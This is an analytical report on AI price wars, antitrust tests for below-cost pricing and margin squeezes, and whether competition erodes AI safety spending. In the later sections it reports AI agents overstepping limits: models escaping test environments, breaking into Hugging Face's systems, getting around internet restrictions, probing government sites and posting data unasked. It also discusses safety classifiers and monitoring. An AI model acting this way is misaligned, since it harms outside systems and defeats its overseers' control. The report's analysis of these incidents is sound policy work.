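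The cloud market's index is lower, at 1,410, but it leaves out the ties between cloud companies and model developers. Google, for example, sells Gemini and also rents computing to Anthropic. The OECD warns that companies active in several layers of the AI industry can favor or bundle their own products, even while model prices fall. These companies can also last longer in a price war if they own their chips, which costs about a quarter as much as renting them, by the earlier estimates. Token prices could fall to a level where a company that owns its chips still profits on each token while competitors that rent lose money.

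## Can competition law reach AI prices below cost?

US law would probably not reach the AI prices described so far, even where a company loses money on a group of customers. A plaintiff has to prove that the price was below cost and that the seller could later earn back its losses, and the second is very hard to prove in a market with so many rivals. European law doesn't require proof that the seller could earn back its losses, but its rules on below-cost pricing apply only to dominant companies.

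### The American test

The current test comes from a dispute over cheap cigarettes, the US Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett had introduced generic cigarettes priced about 30% below branded ones, and its competitor Brown & Williamson responded with even cheaper generics. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to make it raise its prices, which would protect the high profits on branded cigarettes. Liggett lost. The Court held that a plaintiff has to prove two things:

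1. The price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs.
2. The seller had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses (in a monopolization case, a "dangerous probability").

The Court didn't say which measure of cost to use. Many lower courts start from a rule that the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed in 1975. Under it, a monopolist's price is unlawful if it is below average variable cost and lawful otherwise. An equally efficient rival can cover its own variable costs at any price this rule allows, so it has a reason to stay in the market.

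The US Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report it withdrew in 2009, preferred average avoidable cost, which counts everything the seller would have saved by not making the extra sales. In the report's example, a dominant firm makes 1,500 units at a cost of $8 each. When a rival appears, the firm makes 500 more at a cost of $10 each and sells all 2,000 for $9.50 each. Its average variable cost is $8.50, so the price passes the Areeda-Turner test. But the extra 500 units cost more than they sell for, so the price fails the avoidable-cost test. An AI company could likewise pass the first test and fail the second if it cut its price and rented chips at high short-term rates to serve the customers it gained.

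To prove recoupment, a plaintiff must show that prices would probably rise above the competitive level for long enough to repay the losses with interest. Suppose an AI company loses $1 billion on cheap tokens and waits two years for a rival to leave. At 10% interest, it then needs $1.21 billion in extra profit. If other large companies remain, they share the benefit of higher prices without having shared the loss. OpenAI has 31% of API spending in Menlo's data. A company with that share of the market would get only 31% of the extra profit, so customers would have to overpay by about $3.9 billion. The Court gave this sharing of the benefit as a reason to doubt predation by one of several large firms, though it didn't rule it out.

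The strict test is meant to avoid punishing ordinary price cuts. If the seller never recoups its losses, customers have paid less. The Justice Department's report describes how looser rules worked in the *Utah Pie* case of 1967. The Supreme Court sided with a local bakery because a jury could have found that a national competitor's cheap pies had weakened the bakery "in a market of declining prices". By that standard, almost any AI developer could have sued another during the price war of 2026.

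### Is the test too strict?

Hemphill and Weiser write in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing* that predatory-pricing claims have fallen into disuse since 1993. John Kirkwood found in Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle Predatory Pricing* (2022) that no such case had produced an injunction or triple damages in over a generation. He considers two reforms: allowing challenges to prices above cost, or dropping the recoupment requirement for prices below cost.

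Most of the legal experts at the FTC's 2024 workshop were critics of the ruling, so the transcript reflects the objections better than the balance of expert opinion. Liliane Karlinger, an economist at the European Commission, explained that the old argument against predation assumes everyone in a market knows everyone else's costs and can enter or leave freely. But a newcomer may not know whether a large company has low costs or is just willing to lose money. A company that wins one price war may therefore scare off later rivals without fighting them.

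Scott Hemphill argued that selling below cost is itself evidence that the seller expects to recoup its losses, and that the chance of success doesn't have to be high. If the AI company in the example had a one-in-ten chance, it would need a payoff of $12.1 billion instead of $1.21 billion. That is conceivable, since businesses spend $177 billion a year on AI. But Hemphill's inference is weaker for AI than for cigarettes, because idle chips, falling costs and advertising give AI companies other reasons to accept a loss.

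Lewis LeClair, a lawyer who helped bring a predatory-pricing case against Uber, said the judge wondered what Lyft's executives would say about the claim that Uber could raise its prices. The case survived Uber's attempt to have it dismissed but ended before the judge ruled on the evidence. A plaintiff suing an AI company over below-cost prices would similarly have to explain why competition from Google, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and dozens of companies hosting open-weight models wouldn't keep prices down.

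### The European test

The EU's Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a dominant company's price is presumptively illegal if it is below average variable cost. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In *France Télécom* (2009), a case about broadband subscriptions, the court confirmed that the authorities don't have to prove that the company could recoup its losses.

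Karlinger told the FTC workshop that to prove a plan to exclude a competitor, investigators need internal documents showing the strategy, not just an angry email. Companies with an innocent reason for a low price should have documents that show it. Karlinger also thought a recoupment requirement would have blocked several successful European cases, because a predator may lose money in one market and gain in another.

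Proving dominance is the main obstacle to applying this test to AI. European courts normally presume that a company with at least 50% of a market is dominant. Only Anthropic reaches that share in Menlo's data, with 55% of API spending, and those figures come from a survey of American companies.

A similar rule in India leaves newcomers a lot of freedom. Competition Policy International's *India Reliance Jio offers not anti competitive says CCI* reports that India's competition authority rejected a complaint by the phone company Bharti Airtel about Jio's free calls and data, because Jio was a new entrant and not dominant. AI companies now make similar offers in India. According to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, OpenAI offered a year of free ChatGPT Go, and Google gave Jio customers up to 18 months of Gemini Pro. Airtel has partnered with the AI search company Perplexity.

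### An API price cut

OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 closely resembles the facts of *Brooke Group*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain* (2026) describes American developers cutting prices to keep customers who were moving to cheaper Chinese models. A rival could claim that OpenAI sold Luna at a loss to protect the profits on its more expensive models, just as Liggett claimed that its competitor sold generic cigarettes at a loss to protect the profits on branded ones.

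The rival would first need OpenAI's internal records to prove that Luna's new price of $1.20 per million output tokens was below its variable cost. Luna's size is secret, and outsiders can only roughly estimate how large a model could be served at that price. The earlier method of comparing models by size gives a limit of 1.9 trillion parameters if DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.18 per million output tokens to serve, or 260 billion if it costs $1.32.

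The claim would very likely fail on recoupment in any case. DeepSeek's V4 Pro then sold for $0.87, and other companies could keep hosting it even if DeepSeek closed, so OpenAI couldn't raise Luna's price far without losing customers. Under EU law, the claim would fail even earlier, because 31% of API spending is well short of dominance.

A later price rise wouldn't necessarily change the result. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that AI developers will raise prices once they go public "because they have to". But a company that raises its price from below cost to cost only stops losing money. To recoup its earlier losses, it has to charge more than a competitive market would allow.

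### Is training a fixed cost?

The hypothetical company from earlier charges $10 per million tokens. Serving them costs $6, or $13 including training and $18 including all costs. Training is normally a fixed cost, so it would not count under the Areeda-Turner rule, and the price would be allowed.

But LeClair cites an economist's remark that all costs are variable over a long enough period. An AI developer has to keep training new models to stay in business. If a court looked at several years together and counted training as a variable cost, the relevant cost would be $13 and the price would be too low.

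Whether training counts as an avoidable cost depends on when the company paid for it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 Luna when it cut the price, so leaving the price alone wouldn't have saved any of that money. GPT-6 Luna, which it launched in September at $0.50, was a new model, so its training cost would count as avoidable if OpenAI had trained it mainly to undercut a rival.

| How the court treats training | Cost to compare with the $10 price | Result in the US | Result in the EU, if the company is dominant |
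|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and already spent | $6 | Lawful | Illegal only with proof of a plan to exclude a rival, since $10 is below the full cost of $18 |
| Variable, or avoidable | $13 | Below cost, but the plaintiff still has to prove recoupment | Presumptively illegal |

The same problem came up with software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Some experts told the Justice Department that only a measure of long-run cost, which includes development, could identify predatory software prices. The department replied that a company pricing between its avoidable and long-run costs still earns something on every sale, so the price can make sense even if no rival leaves the market.

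That argument is good for a model that already exists, but less convincing for a company that keeps using investors' money to train models that don't pay for themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

### A flat subscription that heavy users overrun

A court would probably judge the $200 ChatGPT plan by comparing the monthly fee with the cost of serving an average subscriber. A subscriber who uses another million tokens within the limit pays nothing extra, so those tokens are priced below cost on any test. That can't be enough to make the plan predatory, because the same rule would make every all-you-can-eat buffet illegal.

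In the earlier example of 100 subscribers, the average cost per subscriber was about $249 a month at an API margin of 75% and $149 at a margin of 85%. The $200 fee is below variable cost in the first case and above it in the second. If the court included cheaper plans with lighter users, OpenAI would have a better chance of passing the test. When prices vary, it is unclear which sales to measure and how widespread the losses need to be, which LeClair lists among the hardest problems in such cases.

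The recoupment requirement would again protect OpenAI in the United States, because monthly subscribers can leave when the price rises or the allowance shrinks. LeClair's theory might get around this: courts should treat a seller's existing high prices to customers with few alternatives as proof that it can recoup. Businesses on the API pay far more per token than heavy subscribers do, so a plaintiff could say that those businesses are already repaying the losses. The Uber case ended before LeClair could test the theory, and OpenAI could answer that it is only charging different customers different prices.

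European law could be a greater threat to OpenAI, since ChatGPT might be dominant among consumer assistants even though OpenAI isn't dominant in API sales. If so, the case could depend on internal documents. A memo about offering higher usage limits than Claude would look like normal competition, but a plan to keep limits high until smaller coding apps closed would be much more serious.

### Margin squeeze

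Because coding apps buy tokens from their own competitors, a law against margin squeezes may fit their situation better than one against predatory pricing. In a margin squeeze, as WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* explains, a company with monopoly power over a wholesale product raises the price it charges a retail competitor while lowering its own retail price. The competitor can't make a profit in between. More generally, there is a squeeze if

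$$p - w - d < 0$$

where $p$ is the supplier's retail price, $w$ the wholesale price of what a competitor needs to match the product, and $d$ the other costs of selling it.

The $200 Claude plan shows how a squeeze can happen without predatory pricing. If its subscribers used 7.1% of June's $8,000 allowance, as in the example of 100 subscribers, they would use an average of $568 worth of tokens each.

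| Per subscriber, per month | Anthropic | Coding app buying tokens at 30% off |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription fee | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of the tokens | $142 (at a 75% API margin) | $398 |
| Left before other costs | +$58 | −$198 |

Anthropic covers its variable cost, so the plan passes the Areeda-Turner test. An app maker charging the same fee for the same use would lose $198 per subscriber, even if its software and staff cost nothing. The app maker could break even only if subscribers used less than about 3.6% of the allowance.

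US law offers the app maker very little help. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers sued a phone company that sold them wholesale access and competed with them for customers. The Supreme Court ruled that the gap between wholesale and retail prices isn't illegal if each price is lawful, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Antitrust ‘Price Squeeze’ Claim*. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Antitrust Price-Squeeze Claims* (2009) adds that a claim over that gap can't succeed if the supplier had no antitrust duty to deal with the competitor. The app maker would have to prove that Anthropic's subscription was predatory, but in this example the subscription earns $58.

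In the EU, a margin squeeze can be illegal even if neither the wholesale nor the retail price is unlawful by itself, as the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Telekom* (2010) and *TeliaSonera* (2011). The usual test is whether the dominant company's own retail business could make a profit if it had to pay the wholesale price. Anthropic's plan would fail that test on the figures above.

An app maker would still have to show that Anthropic is dominant and that the squeeze could harm competition. Replit's move to OpenAI within days is strong evidence against both, because an app maker is much harder to squeeze if it can buy similar tokens elsewhere. The claim would be stronger if programmers insisted on one company's model, or if every major supplier sold its own subscription far below its API prices.

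### Cases so far

The best-known competition and consumer cases against AI companies concern conduct other than below-cost pricing. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC would investigate developers including OpenAI and Anthropic for potential harm to consumers. A private lawsuit, described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), challenges an alleged agreement to slow AI development. An earlier class action, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), challenges Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI.

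### Equal treatment for app makers

*The Inference Bottleneck* argues that predatory pricing is a less likely threat to competing apps than worse service. It proposes special duties for a supplier if many apps depend on it and would find it costly to switch, if its service stays well ahead of the alternatives, and if it also sells major apps that compete with its customers. Such a supplier would have to:

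- give similar customers the same speed and reliability as its own apps, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk
- keep records that auditors can check of how its models choose between its own tools and other companies' tools
- offer similar buyers the same terms, with a quick way to settle disputes.

Auditors would send the same kinds of requests through the supplier's own app and the API, from the same region and at the same service level. They might flag a difference of more than 15% in how long the slowest responses take, or in how often the service refuses requests, if it lasted over a seven-day window and the supplier had no documented reason for it. Fines would depend on the supplier's inference revenue.

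The audit is practical because it doesn't require access to the model or to users' data. But the 15% threshold is only an example, and an app running close to the model may be faster for ordinary technical reasons. The proposal also does little about a margin squeeze. Anthropic could offer every app maker the same speed and API price and still sell its own subscription for less than the tokens would cost those app makers. Coding apps that can switch providers within days might not trigger the duties.

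### Subsidies or competition rules?

Governments could also try to help customers by subsidizing computing or by increasing competition between apps. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) compares these policies in an economic model with one AI provider and two competing app makers. The app makers prepare their own specialized data, pay the provider to fine-tune its model on that data, and then pay for inference. The computing subsidy in the paper is public money for fine-tuning, like the 100 million yuan a year that Beijing's city government has committed.

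| Policy | When it benefits consumers | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| More price competition between apps | Only if computing or data preparation is expensive | Can raise the app makers' profits |
| Computing subsidies | Only if these costs are low | Can raise everyone's profits |
| More competition on quality between apps | Always | Raises the provider's profit and lowers the app makers' |

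Price competition can make AI apps worse as well as cheaper, because an app maker that earns less per customer has less reason to pay for fine-tuning. As computing costs fall, policies that promote price competition may stop working, while subsidies may become effective.

This is a useful warning against judging a policy only by whether it lowers prices. But the model has a single provider, so it leaves out the choice between providers that protected Replit. Qian and colleagues also assume that app makers fine-tune the provider's model, whereas many coding apps mostly buy tokens for a general model.

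### The case against acting early

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that regulators are trying to punish harm before it happens. Barnett mainly discusses partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, in which the technology company supplies money and computing and the developer supplies research. Developers usually work with several partners, so a deal with one doesn't shut out the rest. Barnett thinks the partnerships make it easier for new developers to enter, and points to Nokia and BlackBerry as leaders that lost their markets without regulators intervening.

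The argument matters for token prices because AI companies get some of the computing they use to generate tokens from partners at a discount. If regulators had blocked such deals, OpenAI would probably have paid more for computing in 2025, when its margin was already thin. Anthropic fits Barnett's description well, since it sells Claude through three competing cloud companies. But an efficient partnership may still include harmful prices or contract terms.

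Stucke and Ezrachi take the opposite view in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, arguing that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it later. They write that competition officials have admitted to missing the forces that made companies like Google and Amazon powerful, and that later fines and lawsuits haven't restored competition. Their examples rely heavily on network effects, which seem weak for language models. The case for acting early is therefore stronger against the cloud companies and chipmakers that supply AI developers than against the developers' own token prices.

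## Does price competition reduce spending on safety?

A price war gives AI companies reasons to spend less on safety, but there is little direct evidence that the 2026 price war had this effect. OpenAI even halted some of its most advanced training twice while it was cutting prices. The pressure to release models quickly is probably a bigger threat to safety than thin margins, and it would exist even if tokens were expensive.

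### Money, serving costs and delay

Low prices leave a company with less money for safety work. At a price of $10 per million tokens, the invented company from earlier, which sells ten trillion tokens a year, has $40 million left after serving costs. Safety tests costing $5 million would take an eighth of that. At $7, the company has $10 million left, and the tests would take half. A rival with a fifth of the sales would find the tests even harder to afford, because they would cost it $2.50 per million tokens instead of 50 cents.

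Some safety measures also make each request more expensive to serve. A filter that checks prompts and answers for signs of dangerous use uses extra computing time, so a seller that doesn't run one can charge a little less.

Finally, testing takes time. If a company holds a model back for another month of tests, customers may go to a competitor that didn't wait. This can tempt even a company with plenty of money to test less.

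### A model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

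A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, its payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level $s$, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

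1. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
2. It had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it $\varepsilon/n$.

No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at $s=1$ if $\mu$ is at least $en$.

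With $\mu=1$ and enmity $e=0.5$, two teams would both choose total safety. Five teams would choose $s = 1/(0.5 \times 5) = 0.4$, and the winner would cause a disaster 60% of the time. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Halving it to 0.25 would cut the risk of disaster with five teams from 60% to 20%.

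More competitors don't always make the race more dangerous, though. The table gives the risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A high $\mu$ means skill counts for much more than risk-taking.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=1$ | Five teams, $\mu=1$ | Two teams, $\mu=5$ | Five teams, $\mu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
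| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

If every team's capability is public, adding teams always increases the danger. The leader's safety level is $\Delta/e$ (up to a maximum of 1), where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second-best team. With more teams, that lead is usually smaller, so the leader takes less care.

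AI companies are probably closest to this last case, because benchmarks and customers' own tests show how good each released model is. If so, the gap in model quality between the top two developers matters more than the number of developers. For example, a merger between two trailing developers would raise the HHI without making it easier for the leader to be cautious.

### One race or many sales?

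The race model has one prize, and the competition ends when somebody wins it. AI companies instead sell one system after another for years, so one that releases late loses some sales but not the whole market.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion is about $109 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $150 million in revenue. OpenAI would lose less than that in profit, about $50 million at a gross margin of 33% or $130 million at 85%, because it wouldn't have to serve those tokens. Thin margins therefore reduce the cost of delay, which partly offsets their effect on the safety budget. Customers who can leave within days, as Replit did, can return just as quickly when the delayed model is released.

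Repeated sales give companies a reason to be careful, which the race model leaves out. A company whose AI system causes an accident this year may lose customers for next year's system. In the race model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the one whose carelessness caused it.

The companies may still believe that they are in a race that only one of them can win. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Someone who believes that would see a month's delay as far worse than losing a month's sales. This kind of race has little to do with token prices, and doubling them wouldn't make it less important to be first.

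Financial ties also lower the enmity between AI companies. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic, so it earns money from Anthropic's success. In the race model, lower enmity makes every company more careful.

### What competition did to vehicle inspections

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of competition and safety, but thousands of competing businesses inspect vehicles, and they must all apply the same standard. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied emissions tests in New York State, which licenses private garages to do them. A garage that fails a car risks losing the customer's repair business, and customers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

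The data covered 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Bennett and colleagues counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighborhood and the year. Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to about one in 80 failures. The increase associated with the first competitor was about three times the average. If no facility had a nearby competitor, there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests.

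The higher pass rates could have had causes other than leniency, such as newer cars in busy areas. Bennett and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect was stronger where garages had more to gain from leniency or could get away with it more easily.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
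| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | About 0 |

Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. This pattern is hard to explain unless some garages were cheating. Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't prove competition caused the pattern, because garages choose where to open.

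A newer study from Chile avoids that problem because the government there decides when another company may enter a local market. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the chance that a car passed at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the smog check alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations caught half as many polluting cars. Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition.

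Air pollution rose by about 20% in the Chilean markets that gained a competitor. But traffic accidents didn't increase, even though inspection stations had also become more lenient about brakes and other safety items. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice a dangerous fault and repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to fix a fault that only pollutes other people's air.

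These studies show that competition for customers can weaken a standard, but not that low prices can, because the authorities fix the price of an inspection in both places. Bennett and colleagues even suggest that fixed prices encourage cheating, since a new garage can't attract customers with a discount. AI companies, by contrast, can cut their prices to attract customers.

AI customers also differ from drivers, who want to pass the emissions test whatever their car emits. A business has no similar reason to want an unsafe model. The closest parallel in AI would be a commercial evaluator that developers hire to test their models, because the developer, like the driver, would be paying for a test it wants to pass.

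### The cost of filtering each request

Safety filters have become much cheaper to run. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get dangerous help from Claude, increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new version adds about 1%.

Part of the saving comes from checking all traffic with a light filter and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. The new filters also reuse calculations the main model has already made. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a similar benefit outside Anthropic. On a consumer graphics card, a separate filter model took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request, while a check that reused the main model's calculations added about 4 milliseconds.

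How much this matters depends on the seller's margin. If a filter adds a share $f$ to serving costs, a gross margin of $m$ falls to

$$m' = m - f(1-m)$$

| Gross margin without a filter | With a filter that adds 23.7% | With a filter that adds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 81% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 32% |
| 10% | −11% | 9% |

A company with Anthropic's margin could easily afford either filter. A company that hosts open-weight models at a 10% margin would have lost money with the old one but could afford the new one.

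Price competition could still push sellers toward cheap filters that work poorly. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested filters that run on ordinary processors. On familiar kinds of prompts, one of them nearly matched a filter that needs a GPU, at about a fifth of the cost. On unfamiliar prompts, all the cheap filters scored below 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A customer comparing two sellers would have trouble noticing the difference in quality.

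Filters also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which customers dislike, and this problem is closer to the one at the garages. Anthropic's first version raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or one request in 2,000. If a competitor's model refuses less, a developer may be tempted to loosen its filter even when the filter costs almost nothing to run.

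### Safety budgets and staff

The companies' published accounts don't separate safety work from other research, so outsiders can't tell whether safety spending fell as prices did. Anthropic, at least, doesn't lack money. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of that. He also thinks its prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, though that may reflect what investors like to hear more than the company's budget.

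Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its models broke out of test environments, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (roughly, "OpenAI pauses frontier model training again", 2026). Even at $1 million each, those engineers would cost $150 million a year, while Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter. Losing their product work during a price war probably hurts Anthropic more than the expense of their salaries.

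OpenAI has been spending more on monitoring. Automated systems now watch its most capable models during training and testing, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that they use roughly 20% as much computing as the inference they monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this is an internal research cost that OpenAI won't pass on to customers. Although OpenAI has increased computing for safety, the article also mentions a run of departures from its safety teams, including several senior alignment staff.

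### The releases of September 22

Ten days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed slowing down frontier AI together, the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as part of a price war for cost-conscious businesses.

The releases are weak evidence that companies are neglecting safety, although the timing looks bad. None of the three models was a major step up in capability. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 went through its most rigorous alignment testing so far, that outside groups evaluated it, and that it came with safeguards previously reserved for the more advanced Fable 5.1. If that is accurate, Anthropic cut its prices and extended its strictest safeguards to a cheaper model on the same day. The releases show that companies can promise to slow development of the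 most advanced models and still compete hard on models just below that level. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1, so many more customers can now afford that level of capability.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

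The second pause followed another escape, on September 20, when an AI agent got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

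These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which OpenAI should have kept going. It was losing billions of dollars a quarter in the middle of a price war, and its closest competitor had just said that it didn't need to slow down. Pausing also doesn't seem to have lost OpenAI many customers, since Rippling and Replit were moving work to OpenAI around that time.

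But OpenAI kept ChatGPT and the public API running during the pauses in training. It cut prices three days after announcing the first pause and again during the second. GPT-6 Astra went on sale 16 days after the August announcement, even though *Path to Astra* had just rated it OpenAI's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release, so the timing doesn't prove that it rushed. Holding back a finished model while a competitor sells a similar one would test a company's resolve much more than pausing the training of a later model.

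OpenAI was also reacting to accidents that were already public. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Without that pressure, the pauses might have been shorter or might not have happened.

Some of the changes should outlast the pauses. Staff have to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is a false alarm (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

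Other rules allow a company to lower its safety standards if even one competitor is less careful. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it wouldn't do so lightly and would still be more protective than that developer.

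### Why companies might spend on safety anyway

Business customers want reliable AI, and some safety work makes AI more reliable. In one of the summer's incidents, OpenAI agents found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. A company wouldn't want an agent doing that with its own files, so training agents to stick to their instructions makes the agents easier to sell. Anthropic's success at high prices suggests that many customers will pay for quality.

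Accidents can also cost a developer far more than testing would. Suppose an extra month of tests costs a company $150 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. If the accident would cost the company $10 billion, the tests reduce its expected losses by $200 million, so it should run them even if nobody requires it to.

But much of the damage may fall on other people. If the accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the tests are worth $500 million in total but only $100 million to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little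 about the risks to everyone else. This focus is expected because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but a company also has the most reason to prevent losses to its investors.

The Chilean results fit this distinction. Competition made inspections more lenient in all areas, but the measurable harm was pollution, which mostly affects people other than the customer. In AI, competition is likewise more likely to weaken protections against hacking or weapons development than those against an agent deleting a customer's files.

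High margins don't guarantee care either. Anthropic has an 85% gross margin, but when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026, it found three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment, 北京商报 reports. Two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. OpenAI had similar accidents while making heavy losses, so the size of the margin doesn't seem to have made much difference.

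Companies in a concentrated industry can even weaken a standard together. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more trunk space, which buyers liked, but the cars polluted more. Because of the agreement, none of the three had to worry about losing customers to the others over trunk space or a reputation for cleaner cars.

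## Can a regulator hold a few large AI companies to a safety standard?

A regulator can probably hold a few large AI companies to a safety standard if fines grow with the size of the company and the regulator acts before a model has many users. Inspecting four companies is much easier than inspecting forty. But large companies have more reason to lobby and are harder to shut down, and no company controls an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

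### Why few companies might be easier to regulate

The simplest argument that a regulator can do this is that it has fewer companies to monitor. Safety researchers have made this argument, according to Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023). It matters most for risks that a single careless developer can cause. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 8% with four developers and 55% with forty.

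Large companies also find it easier to pay for compliance, as with the $5 million safety tests in the earlier example. But Vipra and Korinek point out that a fixed cost like this protects large companies from new competitors.

Finally, a large company has more to lose. A developer with $200 million can't pay a $1 billion fine, so any fine above $200 million has no extra effect on it. A developer that expects years of profits can pay the fine and will want to avoid being shut down.

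### How much does a smaller number help?

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money follows a rule if

$$pF \ge g$$

where $p$ is its chance of getting caught, $F$ the penalty and $g$ what it would gain by breaking the rule.

Suppose a regulator can afford four thorough inspections a year, and each has a 50% chance of finding a violation. The industry has $100 billion in annual revenue and would gain $2 billion a year by skipping safety tests. The companies are all the same size, so each would gain an equal share.

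| | 4 companies | 40 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of getting caught | 50% | 5% |
| Gain per company | $500 million | $50 million |
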